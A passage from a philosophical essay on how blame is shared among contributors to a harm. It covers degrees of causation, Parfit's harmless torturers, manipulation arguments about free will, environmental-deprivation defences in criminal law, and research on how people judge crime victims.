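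She also argues that leading theories of causation can't measure the contributions that matter morally. Suppose two soldiers must each press a button to launch a weapon. One presses hers normally, and the other dances on hers. The dancer transfers more energy, but she is not more of a cause of the launch. The but-for test can't measure their contributions either, because an outcome either depends on an act or it doesn't.

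Omissions are harder still. In another of Bernstein's examples, Joe needs $800 for his rent. Two friends owe him $500 each and two owe him $300 each. None of them pays, and he becomes homeless. Intuitively, the friends who owed $500 are more responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all four a degree of 1/2, since each could have saved Joe by paying if one other friend who owed $500 had also paid. The Shapley value gives 1/3 to each of the larger debtors and 1/6 to each of the smaller ones. This is closer to the intuition, but it makes the larger debtors twice as responsible for debts less than twice as big.

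In *More of a Cause?*, Sartorio (2020) concludes that causal contributions don't come in degrees. She illustrates why in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, with the example of a cook who makes a dish with black beans and cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish but could have been replaced by any other beans, while no other herb could replace the much smaller amount of cilantro. The beans are therefore closer to being sufficient, and the cilantro is closer to being necessary. Sartorio thinks there is no principled way to say which contributed more, and that the question makes no sense.

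In the ethics of war, Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre have argued that civilians are not liable to attack because they typically contribute very little to an unjust war. If Sartorio is right, defenders of this view will need another reason to treat civilians and soldiers differently.

But even if causation doesn't come in degrees, contributors needn't be equally responsible. Suppose two people each tip ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of the first person's liquid ends up in the water, but nearly all of the second person's evaporates. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, point out that we can say the first person caused more pollution without saying the first person was more of a cause. Shares make sense here because pollution, unlike a death, divides into parts.

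When the harm can't be divided, or its amount isn't what matters, other things that come in degrees may affect how responsible each person is. Baron and colleagues imagine a company that goes bankrupt after one director's mild negligence loses a million dollars and another's outrageous negligence loses a hundred thousand. If we think the second director is more responsible, his greater negligence can explain why. In another example, three bullies torment a child, and two of them would not have joined in without the ringleader. We can hold the ringleader more responsible because the bullying depended more on him, and calling this a greater "degree of causation" adds nothing to the explanation.

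In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) defend degrees of causation against both arguments. They see no need for a single correct measure, and they cite many experiments in which people give graded causal ratings that vary systematically with the facts. In one, by O'Neill and colleagues, people rated each business that had dumped waste as less of a cause when more businesses had done so, but were no less confident in their ratings. Even so, Illari and colleagues agree with Sartorio and Baron that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility.

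So a wrongdoer who asks for a smaller share of the blame because others contributed needs to say what the others contributed more of, and why that matters. The director can point to the money his colleague lost. But A gains little by pointing out that V was hardy enough to need a second bullet, since V would have lived if A had not fired.

### A thousand torturers

Each of the assassins' bullets was either necessary or sufficient for V's death. Many of the harms that people cause together involve contributions that are neither. Derek Parfit described an extreme case in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

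In Parfit's thought experiment of the harmless torturers, a thousand torturers each start with one victim, who is already in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the difference any single turn makes, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

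Each person who contributes to a collective harm can say that nobody would have felt the difference if he had not taken part. Gunnemyr (2021) calls this the inefficacy argument in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*. People can use it to defend driving a petrol car for fun, or taking a short cut across a lawn that will be ruined if enough people do the same. The argument is about reasons for acting, but it also matters for blame, because it is hard to fault someone who had no reason to act differently.

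Both ways of measuring contributions seem to support the torturers. One press is nowhere near sufficient for severe pain, and it isn't necessary either. If a single press could never make a noticeable difference, however many other people pressed, then noticeable pain doesn't depend on it even in a hypothetical situation. Chockler and Halpern's formula would then give each torturer no responsibility for that pain.

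The fixed-amount assumption does better at first. If each torturer has a thousandth of the responsibility for the pain of each of a thousand victims, his shares add up to one victim's torture, which is what he was responsible for in the bad old days. But Parfit rejected this way of counting because it can favor the choice that saves fewer lives. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Counting by shares favors staying, because your share of saving the miners would be 25 lives, which is more than ten. But the ten other people would then die, whereas all 110 would live if you went.

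### Judging the acts together

Parfit's own answer was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself. The torturers together inflict severe pain on a thousand people, so each of them acts wrongly. This answer also works for *Two Assassins*, where neither assassin makes V worse off than he would otherwise have been, but the two together do.

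We need to limit which sets of acts count, since the torturers' button presses and a stranger's whistling also form a set of acts that together harm people. Parfit proposed that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group such that the harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently. This excludes the whistler. But if the victims would have escaped severe pain if any 200 of the torturers had stayed at home, there are a great many smallest groups, and none of them contains all the torturers.

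Critics also doubt that the answer gives an individual torturer a reason to stop. He may agree that the acts together are terrible and still ask what good it would do for him to stop, since the victims would suffer just as much without him. The reply that he should not take part in something terrible no longer objects to his act because of its effect on the victims.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

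In 2011 Shelly Kagan argued that the torturers are wrong to think their acts make no difference. He starts with a simpler case. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Only every 25th purchase triggers an order, so a customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1/25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens. On average, each chicken bought causes the butcher to order one more.

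Kagan thinks the torturers' case must contain thresholds too. If we asked a victim after each turn of the switch how he felt, he would report mild pain at first and severe pain at the end. His answer must change somewhere, so at least one turn makes a difference he can report.

Suppose a victim can distinguish ten steps between mild and severe pain, and a press is equally likely to be any of the thousand turns. The press then has a 1% chance of raising a given victim's pain by a step. Since it affects a thousand victims, the torturer should expect it to cause ten steps of pain in total. That is as much as taking one victim from mild to severe pain, so the new method is no better than the old one.

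The calculation assumes that the press is equally likely to fall anywhere. If the torturers know that all thousand of them always press, and that the last noticeable step comes at the 950th turn, one of them can stay at home without any victim feeling better. Similarly, a shop that throws away a lot of unsold meat may be very unlikely to change its orders because of one customer. In such cases the expected effect of an act can be far smaller than the average effect.

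Julia Nefsky has also questioned whether there must be a threshold. "Severe pain" is vague, like "bald", and it seems wrong to insist that the loss of one particular hair makes a man bald. A victim might change his answer at some point because he has to choose a word, not because that turn of the switch felt different from the one before. If so, the change doesn't show that the turn hurt him.

### Helping without making a difference

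Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference to whether the outcome happens. The act must be one that could be part of what causes the outcome, and when the person acts, it must still be possible that the outcome won't happen, at least partly because too few people act that way. While the torturers are arriving for work, it may still be possible for the victims to avoid severe suffering because too few torturers press their buttons. If so, each press helps to cause the suffering, which gives each torturer a reason not to press.

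This seems to excuse anyone who acts late enough. If 999 torturers have already pressed and the victims are in severe pain, a lack of presses can no longer spare them. The last torturer does the same thing as the others, but on Nefsky's condition he does not help to cause severe pain. Her view also leaves open how strong the reason not to help is. A torturer may need only a weak reason to stay at home, but someone who needs a car to visit a sick relative wants to know how strong the reason against driving is.

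Gunnemyr gives counterexamples to Nefsky's condition and offers a different account of how a single act contributes. On his view, a person has a reason not to do something if doing it makes a bad outcome more secure, that is, brings it closer to happening or takes it further from not happening. Suppose, to simplify, that the victims suffer severely if at least 900 torturers press. If all thousand press, 101 of them would have had to stay at home to prevent the severe pain. If only 999 press, 100 would have had to. So each press makes severe pain a little harder to avoid, even though no single press determines whether it happens.

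Chockler and Halpern count changes in a similar way, but they use the count to lower each person's responsibility. Gunnemyr takes the change from 100 to 101 to show that the torturer made a kind of difference, and that his press was therefore one of the causes of the pain. So on Gunnemyr's quality-of-will view of blame, a torturer who presses because he doesn't care about the victims is blameworthy for their severe pain as well as for pressing the button.

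The account depends on which possibilities we treat as relevant. If we assume the other 999 torturers will press, severe pain is certain whatever the last one does, so his press can't make it more secure. His press can make the pain more secure if we treat it as possible that many of the others will stay at home. Gunnemyr uses this to explain why people have conflicting intuitions about such cases, and argues that considering the wider range of possibilities is often more correct. But a torturer who knows his colleagues well will want to know why he should consider possibilities he is sure won't happen.

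Being a cause of a harm also doesn't settle how much blame someone deserves for it. On Gunnemyr's account, a single drive in a petrol car is one of the causes of climate change, just as a single press of a torturer's button is one of the causes of the victims' pain. Yet hardly anyone would blame the driver as much as the torturer. The torturer intends to hurt people, and being given a different button doesn't make him a better person.

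## Do parents and society take over part of the blame?

The assassins and the torturers contribute to a harm alongside other people, whereas parents contribute by helping to form the person who later decides to do the harm. At the end of his 1997 argument from cause to blame, Yudkowsky accepted that the outcome of a decision may be "pre-written in our brains", but added that "WE are the writing". Omega thought this was very true, but asked who the writer was.

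Omega objected that a person's thoughts would be predetermined too, and that the outcome could be fixed by reality as a whole rather than by the brain alone, since surroundings affect the brain. Omega's charge of tautology also has some force. If "you" means whatever produces your decisions, then you produce them in any possible world, and this doesn't tell us whether it is fair to blame you for them.

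Omega wasn't disputing the moral issues, but a wrongdoer could use the question in his own defence. The robber could admit that he decided to rob the woman, but say that his parents and his neighbourhood made him the kind of person who would.

### An alien makes Lenin

Yudkowsky addressed this kind of challenge in a June 2008 essay. John stands outside a burning orphanage, torn between fear and duty. One version of him runs away, and another, who started out very slightly different, runs in and saves a toddler. Yudkowsky considers the first choice cowardly and the second heroic, even if an alien built John to make the choice he made. He argues that John really does choose, just as a calculator really does add numbers even though somebody designed it to.

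Suppose an alien created Lenin, knowing that he would enslave millions. Yudkowsky thinks Lenin would be exactly as much of a jerk as he was without the alien, provided that he made his decisions as ordinary people do and the alien didn't override them. The alien would be a bigger jerk than Lenin, but that wouldn't reduce Lenin's blame. By the same reasoning, parents who deliberately raised their son to be a robber would be very much to blame, and he would be no less to blame than any other robber.

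Yudkowsky's reason is that responsibility shouldn't depend on anything that plays no role in the person's brain. Given the state of Lenin's brain, his next decision would be the same whether natural selection or an alien had produced that brain.

However, a person's history does sometimes seem to affect whether we blame them. Suppose two men are equally drunk, and each breaks a window. One chose to get drunk, but somebody had spiked the other's lemonade. Most people would blame only the first man, even if both men's brains were in exactly the same state when they broke the windows. Yudkowsky could reply by tracing the first man's blame to his earlier decision to drink. The second man's excuse is his lack of control, as in Kaiserman's example of the man who becomes violent because of a drug. So the comparison doesn't show that another person's role in someone's history is itself an excuse.

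Yudkowsky also argues from the experience of making a decision. Someone outside the burning orphanage who learns that physics determines everything still has to decide what to do, and knowing about determinism doesn't make the decision any easier. That seems right, but it shows only that determinism doesn't help someone while they are deciding, and John could still offer it as an excuse the next day.

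### Nobody makes themselves

Galen Strawson, the son of P. F. Strawson, thinks the excuse is a good one and that everybody has it. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives several versions of an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. When people act for reasons, they do what they do because of the way they are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for the way they are, at least in certain mental respects.
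3. To be truly responsible for the way they are, they must have intentionally made themselves that way.
4. They could have done this only on the basis of preferences and values they already had.
5. They would have to be truly responsible for those as well, and so must have chosen them on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

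Strawson allows that people can change. The robber might have tried to reform when he was eighteen. But whether he tried, and how far he succeeded, would have depended on what he was like at seventeen, and ultimately on his genes and early experience. If some events in his brain happened by chance, he isn't responsible for those either. The argument therefore applies whether or not determinism is true.

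Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would let it at least make sense to say that God could justly send some people to hell and others to heaven. He thinks even atheists feel they have it. If you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake and someone outside the shop is collecting for Oxfam, it seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you.

Robert Kane replies that people do partly make themselves. When someone is torn between duty and desire, the outcome of their effort may be undetermined, and either outcome helps shape the person they become. Strawson asks why someone whose effort happens to succeed isn't merely lucky. Others suggest that the self stands apart from a person's character and can decide against it. But this self would also decide as it does because of how it is, so the regress starts again.

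A better reply is to reject step 2. Compatibilists, who think responsibility is possible even if determinism is true, typically say that people are responsible for what they do unless something like a compulsion, hypnosis or a threat made them do it. Strawson accepts that this kind of responsibility exists but denies that it could make hell just. Many compatibilists agree, and say that nobody needs a kind of responsibility that could.

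Strawson insists that most people have the stronger kind in mind. He reports that the argument convinced almost all his students, and that only two rejected it in fifteen years. This is some evidence that step 2 is appealing. But people excuse the compulsive thief and blame the ordinary one, although neither created his own character, so they can't be using self-creation as their test.

Strawson's argument does not support blaming the robber's parents instead, because they didn't make themselves any more than he did. If Strawson is right, punishing the robber or his parents is no more just than punishing people for the colour of their hair.

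### Four versions of Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom's argument includes a case that is specifically about upbringing. In all four of his cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and earlier events determine that he will. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, describes them:

- *Case 1*: Just before Plum thinks about what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. They know this will lead him to kill White.
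- *Case 2*: Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him in advance to reason selfishly much of the time.
- *Case 3*: Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason this way.
- *Case 4*: Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

In every case, Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed, such as Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process that produces an act respond to reasons. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in *Case 1*, and that no difference between any case and the next could make him responsible. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible in *Case 4* either, and neither is anyone else whose acts are determined.

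Pereboom denies that the first three cases are different because they include other people who take the blame. He argues that Plum would still not be responsible if a machine that came into existence by chance, with no designer, did what the neuroscientists did. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses a similar example. Natalie is very kind until a strange electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight. She wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. No one manipulated Natalie, so anyone who excuses her is not shifting her blame to a manipulator.

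In a soft-line reply, a philosopher argues that the cases differ in a relevant way. Buckareff compares *Case 1* to an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and decides to produce exactly the movements the man intended. The man isn't really acting, because his movements depend on somebody else's decision. Buckareff thinks that the neuroscientists' intervention makes the causal process deviant in the same way, and that Plum doesn't exercise agency at all.

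This reply doesn't help with *Case 3*, where nobody interferes with Plum's brain when he decides. De Marco and Cyr describe a general worry that whenever someone proposes a condition the manipulated person fails to meet, Pereboom's side can design a new case in which the person meets it. Still, the argument is much weaker if it has to start from Plum's upbringing, because far fewer people would begin by assuming that being raised to be selfish excuses murder.

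Michael McKenna instead takes a hard line, reasoning from *Case 4* back to *Case 1*. An open-minded person who doesn't yet know whether determinism rules out responsibility should have no firm opinion about Plum in *Case 4*. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, this person should have no firm opinion about *Case 1* either. In *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014), McKenna acknowledges that this means resisting an attractive intuition. But Pereboom's premises about the similarity of the cases support reasoning in either direction, so they give us little reason to stop blaming people.

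De Marco and Cyr also discuss a woman called Paru, whose case is a problem for Pereboom's explanation of why Plum isn't responsible. Manipulators give her a killer's values while she is asleep. The next day, it is undetermined until the last moment whether she will choose to kill one neighbour, choose to kill his twin or faint. So if Paru isn't responsible for the killing, determinism can't be the reason.

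McKenna suggests that manipulated people can be just as responsible for what they do afterwards as anyone else, but responsible for fewer things, because they are not responsible for their characters. This idea fits upbringing well. The robber might be fully responsible for the robbery but not for having become callous.

### Is being caused an excuse?

The robber's plea rests on the theory that people don't deserve blame for conduct caused by factors outside their control. A legal textbook's chapter on excuses, *§ 17.03 Underlying Theories of "Excuse"*, calls this potentially the broadest theory of excuse. Moore and the legal scholar Stephen Morse reject it. Morse has described the belief that causation in itself excuses behaviour as the "fundamental psycholegal error".

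One argument against excusing people for acts with causes outside their control is that every act may have such causes, and then everyone would have an excuse for everything. Limiting the excuse to causes we know about wouldn't help, because scientists could then make people less responsible by studying them, even though learning why a person did something doesn't change what the person was able to do.

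The theory also fails to explain the excuses that people accept. A man who acts under a serious threat has an excuse, and so does a woman who kills during a psychotic delusion. Having causes can't be what excuses their acts, because the acts of people without excuses have causes too. Moore and Morse think the difference is that the man didn't have a fair opportunity to do otherwise, and the woman lacked the capacity to reason properly. Morse argues in *Internal and External Challenges to Culpability* that mental states will stay central to blame as long as people see themselves as potentially rational creatures and not just as machines.

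On this view, a terrible childhood can matter a great deal, because it may leave an adult unable to control himself or to understand what he is doing. But the excuse is then the incapacity itself, so someone with the same incapacity from a brain tumour would have the same excuse.

*Resurrecting the Causal Theory of the Excuses* defends the opposite view, that causation excuses. It points out that anyone who thinks causation is irrelevant needs some other way to decide whom to excuse, and that theorists have spent much of their time trying to find one. Criteria such as "capacity" and "fair opportunity" are vague, but that is a smaller problem than excusing everyone, as the causal theory would.

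### Robert Harris

In 1978, Robert Harris and his brother stole a car in San Diego from two sixteen-year-old boys to use in a bank robbery. Harris told the boys he wouldn't hurt them, then shot them both dead. Afterwards he ate what was left of their hamburgers. Watson discussed the case in his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*.

After describing the murders, Watson turns to Harris's childhood. Harris was born prematurely after his father kicked his pregnant mother. His father was violent and sexually abused Harris's sisters. His mother came to blame him for her problems and pushed him away when he wanted affection. At fourteen he went to a youth detention centre for stealing a car, and other inmates raped him there. His sister remembered him as a sensitive boy who cried when Bambi's mother died.

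Watson observes that this history doesn't make the murders seem any less cruel or deliberate, but it leaves people ambivalent. They feel sympathy for the boy he was and outrage at the man he became, and neither feeling removes the other. They may also suspect that they would have turned out just as badly in his place.

Galen Strawson's argument doesn't explain this reaction very well. It implies that Harris was not truly responsible for the murders and that his father was not truly responsible for the abuse. Yet people who read about Harris's childhood usually become angry with his father rather than more forgiving in general.

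Moore and Morse would ask what Harris was capable of when he killed the boys. He could plan a robbery and lie to keep his victims calm, so he wasn't out of control in any ordinary sense. It is less clear whether he could understand why other people's lives mattered. Watson sees blame partly as a moral demand addressed to someone who can understand it, and he raises the possibility that it can't be addressed to people as extreme as Harris. If so, Harris may have been exempt from blame, but so would a man who lacked this understanding after a happy childhood.

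Harris's sister said that most of the nine children in the family had managed to lead useful lives, so growing up in that home didn't guarantee that someone would become a murderer. But Robert may not have had as good a chance as they did, since he may have suffered more or been less resilient.

Harris's history therefore seems most relevant as evidence of what he could do and how hard it was for him. Even if he was able to care about the boys, he may have found it much harder than most people would, and this could make him less blameworthy without excusing him. His father is to blame for the abuse either way. We can blame his father without blaming Harris any less, unless we think there is a fixed amount of blame to share between them.

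### Giving someone a reason and taking over

Kaiserman compares two ways in which one person can get another to cause a death. In both, a runaway trolley is heading towards ten people, and B can divert it onto a track where it will kill only V. In the first case, A wants V dead and sends the trolley towards the ten people because she knows that B will divert it to save them. In the second case, A uses hypnosis to force B to divert the trolley. B would have diverted it anyway, but A's hypnotic command takes effect first.

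Many philosophers have said that in cases like the first, responsibility for the death shifts from B to A. Kaiserman disagrees. B has the same reason to divert the trolley as he would if it had run away by accident, and he responds to this reason in the same way. If we hold him responsible for V's death after an accident, we should also hold him responsible when A made the trolley run away. B isn't to blame for the death, though, because he did the right thing. But when A hypnotises B, B isn't responding to any reason, and Kaiserman thinks only A is responsible for the death.

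There are also cases in between. Suppose B is not particularly ethical or easy to hypnotise. Neither the ten lives nor the hypnosis alone would make him divert the trolley, but together they do. Kaiserman holds that B is partly responsible, to a degree that depends on how much his reason contributed compared with the hypnosis. Threats can be hard to classify for the same reason. Someone who kills because of a threat may have weighed it against the victim's life, or may have panicked without weighing anything.

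Most of what parents do is closer to giving reasons than to hypnosis. A father who teaches his son that only fools pay for things has given him a bad reason to steal, but the son can think about it and reject it. The comparison with hypnosis is imperfect for young children, because hypnosis bypasses B's existing ability to respond to reasons, whereas a small child is still developing this ability, partly with his parents' help. If they raise him so badly that he never develops it, they haven't bypassed anything, but he may have as good an excuse as B.

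### A pigeon, a tourist and a pill

Ordinary people also treat bypassing as especially important. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments. Each included 480 participants recruited online and excluded between 121 and 202 others. In one of the six stories, Cedric is having breakfast outside a bistro when a businessman at his table jumps up, intending to kill him. The table knocks Cedric over, and he dies.

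In the first experiment, some participants read that the businessman jumped up because a pigeon had dropped a nut into some coffee, which splashed him. Others read that a tourist at the top of a skyscraper had dropped a pill into the coffee, as part of a plan to kill Cedric. The drug gave the businessman a desperate desire to kill someone. Across all the stories, people in the businessman's position received an average responsibility rating of 5.74 out of 7 in versions like the one with the pigeon, and 3.52 in versions like the one with the pill. (The rating combined answers about moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation.)

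The other experiments tested the features of this manipulation separately. It made no significant difference whether the first cause was a person or an animal, or whether the person acted intentionally or foresaw what the businessman would do. The table shows how three other features affected the businessman's rating when he intended to kill Cedric.

| What was added to the tourist's role | Rating without it | Rating with it |
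|---|---|---|
| Intending to make the businessman jump up | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intending Cedric's death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Using the drug instead of a dropped nut | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Only the drug brought the average rating below the middle of the scale. Murray and Lombrozo conclude that arguments like Pereboom's can't rely on ordinary intuitions. If the manipulation doesn't include bypassing, people still hold the manipulated person responsible. Manipulation that does include bypassing differs in a relevant way from ordinary determinism, because a determined person's beliefs and desires still lead to the act. They also cite a study by Adam Feltz, which found that people's judgements differed significantly between all four of Pereboom's own cases, including the one about upbringing.

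Some of the smaller reductions may have nothing to do with manipulation. When the tourist meant only to startle the businessman, the tourist's rating was 4.95 if the businessman intended to kill Cedric and 5.43 if he didn't. The businessman's intention came after the nut had landed, so it can't have influenced the tourist. Murray and Lombrozo suggest that when one person intends more of the events that lead to a harm, people see the harm as depending less reliably on anyone else.

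In *Explaining Away Responsibility* (2005), John Monterosso and colleagues gave college students and suburban residents stories about people who had done something undesirable. Some stories explained the behaviour by a physical factor, such as a chemical imbalance, and others by an experience, such as having abusive parents. Participants excused people more when the explanation was physical. How often the factor led to the behaviour had less effect on their judgments.

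This is hard to defend if people are excused because their behaviour was caused, since a childhood that nearly always led to violence would then be a better excuse than a chemical imbalance that seldom did. Participants were more likely to call the physically explained behaviour automatic, so they may have imagined that the chemicals bypassed the person's decisions. But abusive parents can only affect what their son does as an adult through his brain, so a physical explanation and one based on his childhood could both be true of the same act.

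In experiments that Michael Gill and Stephanie Cerce published in 2017, participants blamed a wrongdoer less when told how he came to be the kind of person he was. They thought he had had less control over what sort of person he became, though not that he had acted less freely. This is evidence for Galen Strawson's suggestion that people connect blame with self-creation. But the accounts only reduced blame, whereas Strawson's argument would remove it.

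### A "rotten social background"

Parents often live in bad conditions that they did not choose, so the robber may blame society too. A lawyer tried to make this a legal defence in a well-known case. In 1968, Benjamin Murdock, a young black man, shot and killed two white marines in a Washington restaurant after one of them used a racial insult. Murdock's lawyer argued that a deprived childhood had conditioned him to react as he did. The trial judge told the jury that it was not concerned with whether Murdock had a "rotten social background".

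Judge David Bazelon dissented on appeal in *United States v. Alexander* because he thought the jury should have been free to consider Murdock's background when deciding whether he was responsible. Bazelon later debated the issue with Morse in the *Southern California Law Review*. In *Rotten Social Background* (1985), Richard Delgado considered what form a defence based on a defendant's background might take. One version would cover people whose environment had made them prone to involuntary rage, another would cover people who couldn't control their conduct, and a third would cover people so isolated from mainstream society that they had never absorbed its values.

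The first two versions don't conflict with Moore and Morse's view of excuses, because both versions depend on incapacity. The third is closer to a lack of fair opportunity. If a defendant had no chance to learn that an act was wrong, it seems unfair to blame him for not knowing. But few people are so isolated that they don't know it is wrong to rob or kill, so a defence this narrow would not help most defendants from poor areas.

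A broader defence would apply to anyone whose deprivation had helped to cause the crime. Morse (2011), in *Severe Environmental Deprivation (aka RSB)*, calls such deprivation a tragedy but argues that it should not be a defence, although he recommends other reforms to criminal justice. Most people who grow up poor don't commit serious crimes, which suggests that poverty doesn't usually destroy the ability to obey the law. Treating it as if it did would also insult them. But even if most people can resist a pressure, resisting may be harder for some than for others, and a defendant from a comfortable home may never have faced that pressure.

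Lambert writes in *A Way Out of the "Rotten Social Background" Stalemate* that no court or legislature has ever recognised the defence. She looks for a compromise in Morse's own proposal for a generic partial excuse, which would let a jury find a defendant guilty but less than fully responsible. She connects this with research on scarcity, which suggests that being short of money takes up attention that people need for other decisions. With a partial excuse, a jury wouldn't have to choose between ignoring a man's background and acquitting him.

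Another option is to consider deprivation only when deciding the sentence. In *Recognizing Significant Environmental Deprivation as a Mitigating Factor*, Fredrickson (2024) draws lessons for American federal courts from Commonwealth countries. In 2013, for example, Australia's High Court ruled on the case of William Bugmy, an Aboriginal man who had grown up amid alcohol abuse and violence and had seriously injured a prison officer. The court held that the effects of profound childhood deprivation do not fade with time, and that judges should give them full weight even if the offender has committed many crimes.

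The court added that the same background can support a longer sentence. If a violent childhood has left a man unable to control his temper, he may be less to blame for an attack, but other people may need more protection from him.

### Who is in a position to blame?

Bazelon's second argument was that a court should convict someone only if society's conduct towards that person entitles it to condemn him. This argument concerns what philosophers call standing to blame, rather than the defendant's abilities. Even a person who deserves blame may be able to object that a particular critic is in no position to blame him.

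G. A. Cohen distinguished two objections of this kind. One is that the critic has done something similar or worse, as when a habitual liar condemns somebody for lying. The other is that the critic shares responsibility for the act they are condemning. If a father taught his son to pick pockets, the son can reasonably resent a lecture from him about theft. But this doesn't make the son innocent, and the people he stole from can still blame him.

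The same distinction applies to society. A government might knowingly leave the robber's neighbourhood without decent schools or jobs, and then prosecute him for robbery. Victor Tadros argues that a state can be complicit in crimes that its own injustice makes more likely, and that this complicity undermines its standing to hold poor offenders responsible for them. Duff also argues that a political community may lose its standing to call people to account if it has persistently failed to treat them as full members.

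This argument has an advantage over the deprivation defence, because it doesn't suggest that poor people are less able to control themselves. But it does less to reduce the robber's blame, because his lack of concern for the woman is the same whoever points it out. She may have had no part in the injustice he suffered, and may even have grown up on the same street.

If a state with unjust policies could not try anyone from a deprived area, it would leave many people there without protection from robbery, a further injustice to them. The state could perhaps still detain dangerous people without condemning them, but they would then lose some of the safeguards of a trial. Duff suggests that those who call a wrongdoer to account should be ready to answer for the wrongs they have done to him. A court could then hear what the council and the government had failed to do for the robber, and he would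 still have to explain why he robbed the woman.

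## Does the victim's or a later wrongdoer's choice reduce the first person's blame?

The robber could also argue that he is less to blame because he would not have robbed his victim if she had taken the longer route home. He would be confusing three claims: that her conduct was a cause of the robbery, that it was imprudent, and that it reduces his blame.

Pickard (2021), in *Responsibility and Explanations of Rape*, describes a burglary. A woman is lying drunk on her sofa in her underwear. A man sees her through the window, tries the door, finds it unlocked and takes her wallet in front of her. She tells him not to, but doesn't try to stop him. If she had locked the door, she would still have her wallet, so leaving it unlocked was a but-for cause of the theft. It was probably imprudent too. But it would be absurd for the burglar to say that he is less to blame because she left the door unlocked.

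If a woman leaves her door unlocked and a man steals her wallet, her conduct reduces his blame only if it makes the theft less wrong or makes him less responsible for it. The unlocked door does neither, because the wallet is still hers, he knows that, and he could have walked past the house.

A victim's fault does not necessarily reduce the wrongdoer's blame. Suppose the woman had promised her housemate to lock up, and the burglar took the housemate's laptop as well. The housemate can blame her for breaking the promise, and an insurer might refuse to pay her for the wallet. But she made no promise to the burglar, and people have no duty to burglars to keep them out.

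Pickard says that we ignore the unlocked door in a burglary because leaving a door unlocked violates no norm of property and theft. This explanation isn't quite enough, since most people think that others ought to lock their doors. More importantly, the norm of locking doors exists to protect people from burglars, so a burglar can't complain when someone breaks the norm.

The pedestrian who was looking at her phone when a speeding motorist hit her is a harder case, because roads are safe only if everyone takes some care. Her inattention may mean that his speeding mattered less than it seemed, for example if she stepped out so suddenly that a careful driver would have hit her too. But if a careful driver would have stopped in time, her inattention doesn't make his speeding any less reckless. Civil courts often reduce careless victims' compensation, though Simons (2024) argues in *Victim Fault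 and Victim Strict Responsibility in Anglo-American Tort Law* that the law should not usually judge victims and injurers symmetrically.

### Who holds victims responsible?

People who find the burglar's plea absurd may find a similar one more persuasive in a rape case. In an Irish trial in 2018, the defence lawyer told the jury to consider how the seventeen-year-old complainant was dressed, and mentioned her lace-fronted thong. The jury acquitted the defendant. Pickard argues that such details make people focus on what the woman could have done differently, because many people half-accept norms about how women should dress, drink and behave. It may be true that a particular rapist would not have attacked a woman if she hadn't gone to his home, but Pickard considers this irrelevant to his blame.

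In *When and Why We See Victims as Responsible*, Niemi and Young (2016) investigated who holds victims responsible. They measured how strongly people endorsed "binding" values (loyalty, obedience to authority and purity) and "individualizing" values (caring and fairness). In one study, 254 people recruited online read about a rape and a robbery. In one story, Heather lets a friend bring a man called Paul to her party. She sees Paul sneak upstairs, follows him and finds him in her bedroom, where he attacks or robs her. In another study, 343 people read four stories about sexual assault.

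In both studies, people with stronger binding values held victims more responsible. Across the two studies combined, a person who scored one standard deviation higher on these values rated the victim's responsibility about 0.32 standard deviations higher. Differences in politics, gender and religiosity did not explain this. People with stronger binding values also thought that different actions by the victim could have changed the outcome more (0.33), and that different actions by the perpetrator could have changed it less (−0.22).

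Some of these judgements about victims may be accurate, since Heather could have stayed downstairs. A low rating for the perpetrator is harder to defend, because Paul could have prevented the crime by not committing it.

The study with 343 people also tested the effect of wording. About three-quarters of the sentences in each story had the victim as their subject for 169 people, and the perpetrator for the other 174. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the stories centred on the perpetrator.

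| Rating | Change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's share of the blame | Down about 3 percentage points | 0.24 |
| Victim's responsibility, from 1 to 7 | Down about 0.4 | 0.33 |
| How far the perpetrator forced the victim, from 1 to 7 | Up about 0.7 | 0.58 |

Participants also suggested fewer things that the victim could have done differently. In *Who Blames the Victim?*, a newspaper article about the research, Niemi and Young (2016) advise people who want to increase sympathy for victims to talk less about victims and more about perpetrators.

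These effects are fairly small, and the rewording may have changed more than whom the story focuses on. In one story, a modelling agent called Dan pressures a shop assistant called Lisa into sex. In the version centred on her, she "accompanies him to his studio", while in the version centred on him, he "takes her" there. The second wording makes Dan sound more forceful, so readers may have been responding to a slightly different event.

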